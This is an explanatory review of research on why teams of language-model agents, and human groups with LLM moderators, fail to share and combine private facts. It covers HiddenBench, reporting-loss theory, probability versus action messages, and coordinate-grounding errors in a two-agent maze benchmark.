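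Adding one agent instructed to disagree more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so dissent is not a general remedy. Gemini's teams were already solving most of these tasks, and the dissenter apparently disrupted their discussions.

Even when told to share everything, GPT-4.1 teams remained 27 points below the single agent. The researchers take this as a sign that agents also need a way to identify which facts are critical. It could equally mean that the agents did not follow the instruction.

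### Sharing the facts for the agents

To separate disclosure from integration, Li and colleagues removed the agents' choice about sharing in one condition, Reveal-All, where the software attached everything an agent knew to its first message. In the Secretary condition, the agents decided what to disclose, and an additional agent summarized it after each round. The researchers tested two models on 18 tasks, their own three and 15 chosen at random from the rest.

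They later tried a two-stage protocol on the same 18 tasks and added a third model. In the exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
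|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Reveal-All | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

The researchers conclude from the Reveal-All results that agents can integrate facts once they have them, but fail at getting those facts into the discussion. They rule out individual reasoning, memory and aggregation as the main causes. The transcripts fit this account. Agents running the better models noted when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew, while those running weaker models agreed on East Town before the private facts had come up. In the plain-language summary, Li and colleagues describe agents that kept repeating what they already had in common and rarely asked about anything else.

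The two-stage protocol probably works because it comes close to full disclosure. The average agent has about five facts, four shared and one private, and has to state two to four of them over two rounds. Asking for a reason against the favourite also helps the agent choose which facts to state, since the private facts are usually the best evidence against that option. In the evacuation task, for example, an agent that knows about a fire has an obvious objection to East Town.

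The gains are probably smaller than the table suggests, because the scores for ordinary discussion are implausibly low. In the dissent experiment, which appears to have used the same three handwritten tasks for every model, teams without a dissenter scored 23.3% with GPT-4.1, 88.9% with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 66.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Those three tasks are among the 18. Even if every team had failed the other 15, the averages across all 18 would have been 3.9%, 14.8% and 11.1%. Two of the three scores in the table are lower than the corresponding averages.

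The agents must have discussed the tasks under different conditions in the two experiments, perhaps with fewer rounds, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. A fairer baseline may be each model's average over all 65 tasks, which is about 34% for GPT-4.1, 55% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 39% for Flash-Lite. Against these averages, the two-stage protocol gained roughly 46, 18 and 35 points, instead of 76, 55 and 70. These gains are still substantial, and Reveal-All still brings both models close to a perfect score.

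### Is disclosure really the bottleneck?

Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 could solve it at least 80% of the time when given all the facts. This filter largely determined in advance whether GPT-4.1 could use the facts once they were shared, so it is unsurprising that the model could also solve these tasks when its teammates supplied the facts. The filter would also have excluded most tasks, if any exist, on which agents disclose everything and still fail to combine it.

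The filter is a reasonable choice for studying disclosure, because it ensures that a team's failure is not due to an impossible puzzle. But it means that HiddenBench can't measure how often agents fail at integration in general. The Silo-Bench tasks, where a single agent often fails even with all the data, have the opposite limitation. They also make disclosure easier, since the instructions state that no agent has enough information alone. Each benchmark removes much of the difficulty found in the other, so their results are compatible.

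The Reveal-All result was still not guaranteed. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, people who stated a preference before seeing all the facts mostly stuck with a wrong choice. HiddenBench agents also voted first, but nearly all voted correctly after reading the revealed facts. Either language models are less attached to their first choice than people are, or the agents had no record of it. The published prompts for the discussion and the final vote include the group's messages but do not restate the agent's first vote.

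#### What the secretary changed

The secretary, which summarizes the conversation and can't add facts of its own, raised Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 71.3%. If the agents had failed only because nobody disclosed the private facts, the summaries should have made little difference.

One explanation is that the agents had mentioned the facts but lost track of them. Suppose B mentions the dam in the second round, and the group spends the next ten rounds discussing the hotels in West City. A summary that lists the dam every time keeps it in view. If this explanation is right, the agents failed to retain or integrate the facts, which the researchers say they have ruled out.

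The summary may also have prompted the agents to disclose more, in which case the problem was disclosure after all. For example, when D reads in a list of known facts that a truck was heading to the tunnel, it can see that the fire matters and that nobody has mentioned it. Counting the private facts the agents stated with and without the secretary would show which explanation is right, but the published results for this experiment give only the accuracy of the final votes.

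Reveal-All does not settle the question, because it changes where the facts appear as well as whether agents share them. It puts them all in the first few messages, whereas in an ordinary discussion they may be scattered among dozens of messages about other things. An agent that can use eight facts from four consecutive messages may still overlook one mentioned only once, many messages earlier.

The size of the secretary's effect is as uncertain as that of the other gains. Gemini-2.5-Flash's improvement is about 16 points instead of 54 when compared with its average over all 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 24.1% with a secretary, which is below its 65-task average, so it may not have benefited at all.

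#### One or two sentences

The standard instructions in HiddenBench tell agents to keep each response to "just one or two sentences", which must keep them from sharing some facts. An agent in the evacuation task has eight facts, too many for two sentences, and it can't tell that the other agents already have seven of them. If it recommends East Town and mentions the volunteers there, it can follow the instructions and still omit the fire.

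The limit also complicates two of the experiments. Reveal-All bypasses it because the software attaches the facts to the message, so part of the improvement may come from allowing longer messages. When the researchers told agents to share all their information, the agents probably read that request immediately after the instruction to be brief, where the template has a slot for additional instructions. The resulting 46.7% may therefore understate what a plain request to share can achieve.

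Short messages are probably not the whole explanation, though. Each agent typically has only one private fact, which takes one sentence, and it can write up to 30 sentences over 15 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro's teams reached 67.1% on the benchmark, so good discussions are possible with short messages. The two-stage protocol asks for only one or two facts at a time and still works well. Agents tend to choose badly which facts to mention when they have little space.

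Imel and colleagues used the same instructions in two-round discussions with three other models. They found that agents stated at most 2.4% of private facts in full, although their text-matching method probably misses paraphrases. An agent limited to two sentences per message can write only four sentences in two rounds, so the limit should matter more there than in a 15-round discussion. Rerunning the benchmark without the instruction to be brief would be a simple way to measure its effect.

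Teams probably fail on HiddenBench mainly because the models don't share the decisive facts, given how much teams improve once those facts are shared. The broader claim that models can integrate whatever their teammates tell them applies only to short puzzles that a single model can already solve.

### When a language model helps people share

Two recent experiments tested whether human groups make better decisions when they share more facts. In both, a language model that did not know the right answer moderated the discussion of a hidden-profile task. People may fail for different reasons than models do, but these experiments recorded which facts came up, and the HiddenBench results do not show this.

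In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each of the ten facts about a city counts as plus one for an advantage or minus one for a drawback, Eldoron was the best choice with 6, followed by Myloria with 2 and Cragnio with 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and Myloria scored highest in every member's subset, with 3.

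Groups had no help, a single message encouraging them to share, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, asking quiet members to contribute and keeping track of the pros and cons. Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

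The decisions did not improve. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the advantages and drawbacks raised in its discussion. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and 60% of those without help.

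The additional facts that GPT-4o drew out hardly changed which city the disclosed evidence favoured, so evidently few of them were decisive. In at least 40% of its groups, the disclosed facts favoured Eldoron but the group chose another city. Groups also responded much more strongly to facts about Myloria, which each member had preferred at the start, than to facts about Eldoron.

Some of the second problem may come from disagreement about how to judge cities. Nobody told the participants to weigh every fact equally, and a person might reasonably care more about transport than about humidity. The experiment also had no groups in which everyone saw all 30 facts, so we don't know how many people would have chosen Eldoron with complete information.

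*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a better result. The study asked 138 groups of three people to choose among three candidates for a professorship, and told them that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each. GPT-5 could summarize the discussion, argue against an emerging consensus or encourage a quiet member to speak, and it intervened only when it judged that this would help. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private assistant.

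With either kind of help, 56.5% of groups chose A unanimously, compared with 32.6% without help. But disclosure rose significantly only when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group. Those groups mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about A, compared with 1.9 with private assistants and 1.7 without help. Disclosure therefore can't be the main reason the groups with private assistants did just as well.

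Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group could have identified A as the best candidate from what they had read or heard by the end. The results below combine their categories into two.

| Members who could identify A | No help | Private assistants | One assistant for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups chose A (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
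| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups chose A (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

The groups with a shared assistant were better informed, since half of them are in the bottom row, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But better disclosure explains only about 3 of the 24 percentage points they gained. If they had succeeded at the same rates as the groups without help, 21% in the top row and 50% in the bottom one, about 36% of them would have chosen A, whereas 56.5% did. The numbers of groups are small, but the calculation doesn't support the idea that GPT-5 helped mainly by bringing out facts.

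The rest of the gain may come partly from better use of the facts and partly from more agreement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a group with a correct majority could succeed by persuading the lone dissenter. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. The tendency to agree may also explain why many groups chose A although at most one member had enough information to identify it, since the others could have followed that member.

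This task was easier than the one with the cities. The participants knew to combine the facts by counting exceptional ratings, and they had no shared mistake to overcome, because each member's information initially favoured a different candidate, with one member's favouring A. GPT-5 also had an advantage over GPT-4o. When it wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed which qualities each member had private information about, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person about a candidate's teaching or funding. The agents in HiddenBench get no such list, so neither they nor a moderator could know at the outset to ask D about the fire.

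## What must a message contain for a joint answer to be possible?

A team can reliably reach the right answer only if its messages differ between situations that call for different answers. If they don't, the receiver will fail however well it reasons. Chu and Shen illustrate this with a delivery. One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and each type is equally likely in both cases. If a third agent asks each of them how likely the order and the delivery are to match, both correctly answer 50%, whatever they have seen, and the third agent learns nothing. If the two agents name the connector types instead, the third agent only has to compare them.

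Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for successful communication. A message is sufficient if it keeps everything the joint answer needs. Selection means the sender picks out and sends the relevant facts. Utilization means the receiver decodes the message and integrates the facts correctly. The two 50% reports fail on sufficiency. HiddenBench and Silo-Bench let agents word their own messages, so neither isolates this problem.

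Chu and Shen tested each requirement with a separate task. They used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model (9 and 27 billion parameters) and, as a check, Google's smaller Gemma 4 E4B. A program generated the cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible prediction for each case.

### What a probability leaves out

To measure what a type of message loses, Chu and Shen score predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and ln 2, or about 0.69, for one who said 50%, whatever happened. The unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

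The reporting loss is the difference between two such scores:

reporting loss = lowest expected log loss using the agents' exact probabilities − lowest expected log loss using all their facts

In symbols, this is Δ = R*(P*) − R*(U) = I(Y; U | S, P*), where Y is the answer, U the private facts, S the shared facts and P* the agents' exact probabilities. The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much someone who already had the shared facts and every agent's probability could still learn about the answer from the private facts. For the connectors, the reporting loss is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The definition assumes that every agent reports exactly the right probability, so any loss comes from the format, not from agents' mistakes.

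Sometimes probabilities are enough. In the monitoring task, three agents estimate whether a machine is faulty. Each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three know the result of a shared inspection. The sensors err independently of one another, which makes the reporting loss zero. The receiver can work out the exact joint probability from the three reports, but it has to correct for the inspection, because each agent has already counted it:

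joint odds = (odds of A × odds of B × odds of C) ÷ (odds from the inspection alone)²

Suppose an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault, A's sensor agrees, and B's and C's sensors disagree. A reports 87.5%, and B and C report about 56% each. The formula gives the correct joint probability, 56%. Averaging the reports would give 67%, and multiplying the odds without the correction would give 92%, because that counts the inspection three times. With the corrected formula, the reports from both Qwen models produced the exact joint probability for all 32 combinations of readings.

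The compatibility task extends the connector example. An order and a product each have a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the agents have to decide whether the product meets the order's requirements. The corrected formula for pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the formula's 16 errors were due to the message format. Its 73% accuracy is barely better than always answering "no", which would be right 72% of the time because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

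Chu and Shen also tested whether the reporting loss predicts how much worse a team does. In their task, each of two agents has a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a two-bit code. Whether the bits agree is an extra clue to the answer, but either bit alone reveals nothing. The researchers varied the reliability of the sensors and of the clue to produce nine reporting losses. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the gap between pooling probabilities and reading the facts was always within 0.020 nats of the prediction.

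The smaller model often made mistakes with the facts. Counting its invalid answers, it did worse with all the facts than with pooled probabilities in six of the nine settings. A formula pooled the probabilities, but the model had to interpret the facts itself. Switching to a sufficient message can therefore make a team perform worse if the receiver can't interpret it reliably.

### Asking before answering

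In the lookup task, the table problem described earlier, one agent has a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry the team needs. Chu and Shen used tables of 16 and 64 entries and limited the messages to 64 tokens in total. When the second agent asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the table's owner had to send entries without knowing which one was needed, the models answered 74 correctly.

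A program sent seven entries in each of those cases, and the entry needed to answer the question was among them only 29 times. In the other cases, the models guessed. They did somewhat better than a coin toss, presumably because exactly half the entries in every table are "yes", so the seven they received gave them some information about the others. When both agents knew the question from the start, the models answered all 100 cases correctly either way.

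Asking first helped partly because the messages were wordy. Labelling every entry in a 64-entry table takes 460 tokens. Hexadecimal notation packs four yes-or-no entries into one character, so the whole table and the question take at most 33 tokens. When the researchers retested 50 cases in this format, without anyone asking first, the 27-billion-parameter model answered all of them.

For some problems, packing information into a message more efficiently is not a practical substitute for several rounds of messages. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove how much communication different tasks require when agents run an idealized version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. If every agent knows which item to look up, the agent that holds it can report it, and the amount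 of communication stays the same however many agents the data is split among.

A question with several steps is harder. Suppose the team must name the boss of George's friend. A knows that George's friend is Mary, and B knows that Mary's boss is Paula. B can't tell that its fact matters until A mentions Mary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the communication needed grows in proportion to the number of such steps. In the worst case, adding agents does not make the process faster.

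#### What the models chose to send

Chu and Shen also let the models choose which facts to send, and checked which ones arrived. In the lookup task without a question, the larger Qwen model sent an average of 4.9 entries and the smaller one 2.8. Seven would have fit, but the instructions suggested at most five. The number of correct answers out of 100 fell from 74 to 69 and 66.

In 32 of 50 cases, Gemma's question never reached the agent with the table, nearly always because Gemma sent an empty message. As a result, Gemma did no better when it was supposed to ask first (35 correct) than when the table's owner sent entries unprompted (37 correct). It was correct in all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the final reader.

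The smaller Qwen model also left out the question in a few cases. Across all message limits, it made 18 errors in the lookup conversations, and the question was missing in every one. The reader still gave a probability of 0 or 1 in 17 of them. Anyone who saw only these answers would probably have blamed the reader's reasoning.

The models also discussed the compatibility task in turns, and got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. Every error occurred in a conversation that lacked a necessary fact, and the same model answered correctly once it had all the facts. The first speaker could have fitted its three relevant facts into its message, but the instructions advised it to send at most two. HiddenBench has a similar limit of one or two sentences, so in both experiments the researchers' instructions encouraged agents to leave information out.

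### When the whole message arrives

A table of 1,024 entries can be written in hexadecimal as a string of 256 characters. Chu and Shen gave the larger Qwen model the complete string and the question, with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. Since no information was missing, the three errors must have occurred while the model was reading the table or working out the answer. When the researchers repeated the test with identical prompts and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model answered all 25 correctly.

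The first result supports the claim by Liu and colleagues that agents can have enough information and still fail to use it. The second suggests that such failures don't always reflect a fixed limit of the model, since they can disappear when it is allowed more reasoning. An experiment with a single, modest reasoning allowance can't distinguish a fixed limit from too little reasoning. However, there were only three errors, and the task is an easy test of integration because the model only has to find and unpack one entry. Combining many facts could remain difficult however much the model reasons.

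Asking first also produced 25 correct answers out of 25, and the agents exchanged only 28 tokens per case instead of about 244. But the shorter messages did not save computation, because asking first took three calls to the model instead of one and about eight times as many tokens in total, counting prompts and reasoning.

The information limits in these experiments hold for any model, but the error rates may not. The tasks are synthetic, and the models are small and quantized, with parameters stored at reduced precision to save memory. In most tests, agents selected facts by number and software copied them into the message, so a sender could omit a fact but could not misquote it or word it vaguely, as agents that write freely can.

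### Passing a message along a chain

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a more general version of the reporting-loss result. If a message leaves something out, later agents cannot recover it by reasoning unless they get new information from elsewhere. Under log loss, the loss from any message has the same mathematical form as the reporting loss, and these losses add up when one agent passes a summary to the next.

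One experiment used 200 multiple-choice exam questions. A single copy of GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly. In a chain of three agents, only the first saw the question, and the last had to choose an answer from the second agent's message. Accuracy fell to 43.5%. In a chain of five, it fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

On 50 of the questions, chains of three agents did better when they passed on a probability for each option (75.2%) than when they wrote prose (58.1%). This is not a fair comparison of formats, because the first agent in the prose chain was told to analyse the question without answering it, while an agent that assigns probabilities to the options has nearly answered it. The experiment does show how much accuracy a chain can lose when its first message omits the conclusion and later agents can't see the original question.

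Leaving things out can also help, because a long history may distract the receiver. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off as a formula:

gain from a shorter message = irrelevant and relevant detail removed − β × relevant information lost

The weight β represents the receiving model's ability. A weak model is easily distracted and benefits from a short summary, while a strong one can find the relevant information in a long history, so a summary can hurt it more. Yu and colleagues had models do the same sequence of subtasks either with the full history or by handing each subtask to a new agent with a short message. The table shows the gain or loss from using short messages, in percentage points.

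| What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place and state of a household object (ALFWorld) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Exact names, times and results from office software (WorkBench) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Details that affect a whole travel plan (TravelPlanner, hard constraints) | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The results fit the idea that short messages work when the next agent needs little information, and that stronger models benefit less from short messages. But Yu and colleagues judged how much information a message would lose from the task itself instead of measuring it, so the formula explains the pattern better than it predicts new cases.

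They also deleted needed facts from the messages. Without the object's location and state, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on the household tasks fell from 89.5% to 84.3%, and the two weaker models' rates fell by 1.5 points each. The drops are probably small because an agent that doesn't know where an object is can still search for it. A missing fact does the most harm when the receiver has no other way to find it, as in the connector example.

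### Why preferred actions hide evidence

Agents can't always send each other all their facts, which may be too long or in a form the receiver can't interpret. A simple alternative is for each agent to name the action it prefers. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares this with stating a probability for each action, and proves that which of the two agents send can determine whether a team ever combines its evidence.

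Their example is the chained-parity task. Two agents, A and B, have to choose between action 1 and action 0. Three hidden bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, determine the chance that action 1 is right. A knows the first and third bits and B knows the second:

chance that action 1 is right = 0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

Each product, or parity, builds on the one before, so neither agent can calculate the last two terms alone. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The products are then +1, −1 and −1, and the agents exchange these messages:

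| Round | Speaker | If agents send probabilities | If agents send actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | 1 |

In round 1, A hasn't seen B's bit, so the last two terms are as likely to raise the probability as to lower it, and A reports 0.70. It would have reported 0.30 if its first bit had been −1, so B can infer the first bit, combine it with its own and report 0.55. B would have reported 0.85 if the second bit had been +1, so A infers that the bit is −1. A now has all three bits and arrives at 0.45, which makes action 0 the better choice.

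With action messages, A starts by naming action 1, and B again infers the first bit from this. But B prefers action 1 whether its own bit is +1 (0.85) or −1 (0.55), so A learns nothing from B's reply. A's estimate stays at 0.70, and A names action 1 again. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a chain of any length, if the first weight is larger than the second, every action message repeats the first bit, however long the agents talk. Probability messages add one new bit per round until the estimate reflects all the bits.

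With these weights, agents that exchange actions make the worse choice whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, which happens in a quarter of cases. The loss in accuracy is small because the evidence in those cases is almost balanced. Overall, their choices are right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for agents that exchange probabilities.

Probabilities work here, unlike for the connectors, because A's first bit matters on its own. If its weight were zero, A would report 0.50 whatever it saw, B would learn nothing, and neither agent could move from 0.50. The proof also requires every combination of bits to lead to a different probability, so that the number encodes the evidence. After 20 rounds there would be about a million possible values, so the agents would have to state and interpret very precise numbers, and rounding them would lose evidence.

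### Correcting biased probabilities

The proof assumes that the agents report the right probabilities. Language models are often overconfident or underconfident, and they tend to agree with what someone else has just said. Shi and colleagues model both faults at once:

report = 0.5 + c × (right probability − 0.5) + λ × (previous report − 0.5)

An agent is overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if c is below 1. A positive λ pulls the agent's report towards the previous speaker's.

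In the example above, B should report 0.55. If it is slightly underconfident (c = 0.8) and strongly influenced by A's 0.70 (λ = 1), it reports 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.74 instead. A expects either 0.55 or 0.85, so it interprets 0.74 as 0.85, the nearer value. It then infers the wrong second bit and estimates 0.95 for action 1, when the correct value is 0.45. With action messages, A would have made the same choice, but with an estimate of 0.70.

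Shi and colleagues correct such reports using earlier conversations for which the right action is known. They train a small model to predict the right action from the current report and the previous message. In the example, action 1 is right 55% of the time when a report of 0.74 follows one of 0.70, so the correction replaces 0.74 with 0.55. The corrected probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the action is right, and they stay calibrated after accounting for the previous message.

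However, a calibrated report can still lack the information needed for a joint answer. The two 50% reports about the connectors are perfectly calibrated but useless. Correcting a report can remove a distortion, but it can't add evidence that never affected the report.

### Probabilities in a maze

Shi and colleagues then used a maze task from an earlier benchmark. Two agents each see half the cells of a six-by-six grid and must agree on every move towards the goal. They exchange four rounds of messages before each move, and one wrong move ends the attempt.

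Small transformers trained for the task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, while those that exchanged actions stopped improving. In one maze, the first agent gave moving right a probability of 49% and moving down, the correct move, 39%. The second agent raised the probability of moving down to 89%, and after four rounds it was 99%. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, success fell from round to round. Correcting for the distortion in both the current report and the previous message restored nearly all of the lost success.

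These transformers had an advantage over general-purpose language models, which have to interpret a partner's numbers without such training. The researchers trained a new transformer for each round on the messages from the round before, so each could learn what its partner's numbers meant in practice.

Four OpenAI models that had not trained on the mazes benefited much less. Stating probabilities worked no better than naming actions for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled each model's average success rate after four rounds, but they still did far worse than the trained transformers.

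Much of that improvement may have little to do with sharing evidence. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right. This did about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds, which is weak evidence that GPT-5 used the finer differences between probabilities. The test included only 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each.

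A probability can also be estimated by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how often it gives each answer. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as the correction did, but it did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers agreed with one another more often than they were right.

Agents that could send their full responses did worst, with a success rate close to zero for both models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. Yet each agent could have sent its map in 36 characters, which would have been enough because overlaying the two maps gives the whole maze. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the complete map. It is unclear from the success rates whether the senders left out their maps or the receivers misread them.

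## Do two copies of a model understand each other's facts?

Two copies of a model can misunderstand each other because nothing guarantees that they will use a symbol or coordinate in the same way. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) introduced the maze task that Shi and colleagues later used to compare probabilities with actions. Davidson's team tested 32 models, and nearly all did worse in pairs than alone. In some conversations, an agent stated a true fact and its partner applied it to the wrong part of the maze. Other pairs failed for simpler reasons, such as never describing their maps.

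Grounding, a term from psychological research on conversation, means making sure that both sides mean the same thing by a word, symbol or coordinate.

### The maze task

The two agents each see about half of a six-by-six maze. They have to agree on every move, and they fail if they step into a wall. Walls fill about 30% of the cells, and the average solution takes seven to nine steps.

The software doesn't update the maps or report whether a move worked, so the agents have to use the conversation to keep track of their position. The software stops after 50 turns, or earlier if an agent writes a phrase that declares the maze solved. The instructions don't tell the agents how to describe cells or moves, because Davidson and colleagues wanted to see whether the agents could work that out themselves.

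The free format makes grading harder. GPT-4.1 reads each conversation and extracts the agreed moves, and a program checks them against the maze under many possible coordinate systems, keeping the most favourable interpretation. There are two scores. The success rate counts complete solutions, and the weighted outcome gives credit for progress:

weighted outcome = (steps from start to goal − steps left from the last valid position) ÷ steps from start to goal

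If the shortest route has eight steps and a pair hits a wall two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75.

### One agent with two half maps

The benchmark has three conditions, with about 100 attempts per model in each.

| Condition | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| One agent, complete map | Find a route. |
| One agent, both half maps | Merge the maps and find a route. |
| Two agents, one half map each | Exchange and understand the facts, merge them, track the position and agree on every move. |

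The middle condition, in which one model gets both half maps, is a control that Silo-Bench and HiddenBench lack. A drop between the first two conditions shows how hard it is to merge the maps, and any further drop in the third has to come from working as a pair. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half maps than with a complete one. Nearly all did worse when two copies had to talk than when one model had both halves.

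These are the results for pairs of identical models:

| Model | Weighted outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-5 is the exception to the general decline. Its few recorded failures were grading errors, because it wrote "r1c2" for row 1 and column 2, a notation the grading program did not recognize.

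o3 is the clearest case of a loss from working in pairs. Davidson and colleagues published the single-agent scores only as a chart, but they also checked the grading by sampling successes and failures separately, and for o3 the single-agent sample contained no failures. So o3 apparently solved every maze alone, with one map or two, whereas pairs of o3 agents solved 66%. Merging the maps can't have been the obstacle. The exact size of the loss is less certain, since different grading models disagreed about o3's conversations more than about most others.

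This comparison is possible because the grid is small. On grids larger than six by six, most models did much worse with two half maps, although GPT-5 and o3 could still handle 12 by 12 grids. In bigger problems, integrating facts could therefore become a serious obstacle even for agents that understand each other perfectly.

### One coordinate, two cells

In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent writes cells as (row, column) without saying so, and the second writes them as (column, row). Both place the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so they don't reveal the difference. The first move can go right or down.

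| Cell | What is there | On the first agent's map | On the second agent's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Path | Path, at (1,2) | Hidden, at (2,1) |
| Below the start | Wall | Hidden, at (2,1) | Wall, at (1,2) |

The first agent suggests moving right to (1,2). The second agent's map has a wall at what it calls (1,2), so it objects and suggests moving down to (2,1). The first agent then accepts that (1,2) is a wall, even though its own map shows a path there, and agrees that moving down is safe, although that move leads into the wall.

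By this point, the agents had exchanged every fact they needed for the first move, but the first agent had put the second agent's wall in the wrong cell. Better planning from that mistaken map would not have helped. Someone who saw only the final score, or even a list of the facts each agent had received, could easily mistake this error for a failure to integrate the facts.

Besides the coordinate problem, the first agent had reported (2,1) as clear when its map hid that cell. It later wrote that the second agent had confirmed the path there, although the second agent had said the cell was hidden on its own map. The second agent also mixed the two coordinate systems, since in its own system (2,1) is to the right of the start, not below it.

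The agents had a chance to notice the misunderstanding. Both maps show the same maze, so a cell can't be a path on one and a wall on the other. The first agent saw such a contradiction and resolved it by assuming that a wall on either map was real, when it should have asked which number was the row.

The odds of a dispute were 40% lower between identical models than between different models, but this does not mean that identical models understood each other better. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that apparent acceptance can hide a misunderstanding. Disputes between identical models were as likely to be about strategy or the meaning of a message as disputes between different models were.

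### Why the first message matters

o3 and GPT-4.1-mini open the conversation very differently. In an example from the paper, o3 numbers the rows and columns from zero at the top left, states that the row comes first and goes through all 36 cells of its map. It then asks about the cells it can't see and where its partner is. GPT-4.1-mini explains a few symbols, mentions that it can move right and asks what its partner sees near the start. It proposes no coordinates and leaves out most of its map.

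Many of the smaller models never shared their maps, so these pairs had problems with disclosure as well as grounding. They asked about nearby cells as they went and often described moves only as "right" or "down", which makes it harder to keep track of their position.

The style of the first message also influences the reply. When GPT-4.1-mini sent the first message and suggested moving right, o3 sent a similarly short reply about the next few cells, which used coordinates but did not include its whole map. When o3 went first, GPT-4.1-mini adopted o3's coordinates.

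This may be why the order of speakers has such a large effect on some pairs:

| Stronger and weaker model | Success, stronger first | Success, weaker first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 63% | 18% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70% | 78% |

Each row compares the same two models, so their ability to solve mazes can't explain the difference. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, since the margins of error reach 13 points.

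The last row suggests that the content of the opening matters more than the strength of the model that writes it. Gemini-2.5-Pro tends to write short messages. When it opened conversations with the much weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the pair solved 34% of the mazes. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is weaker than Pro but writes more, reached 53% with the same partner.

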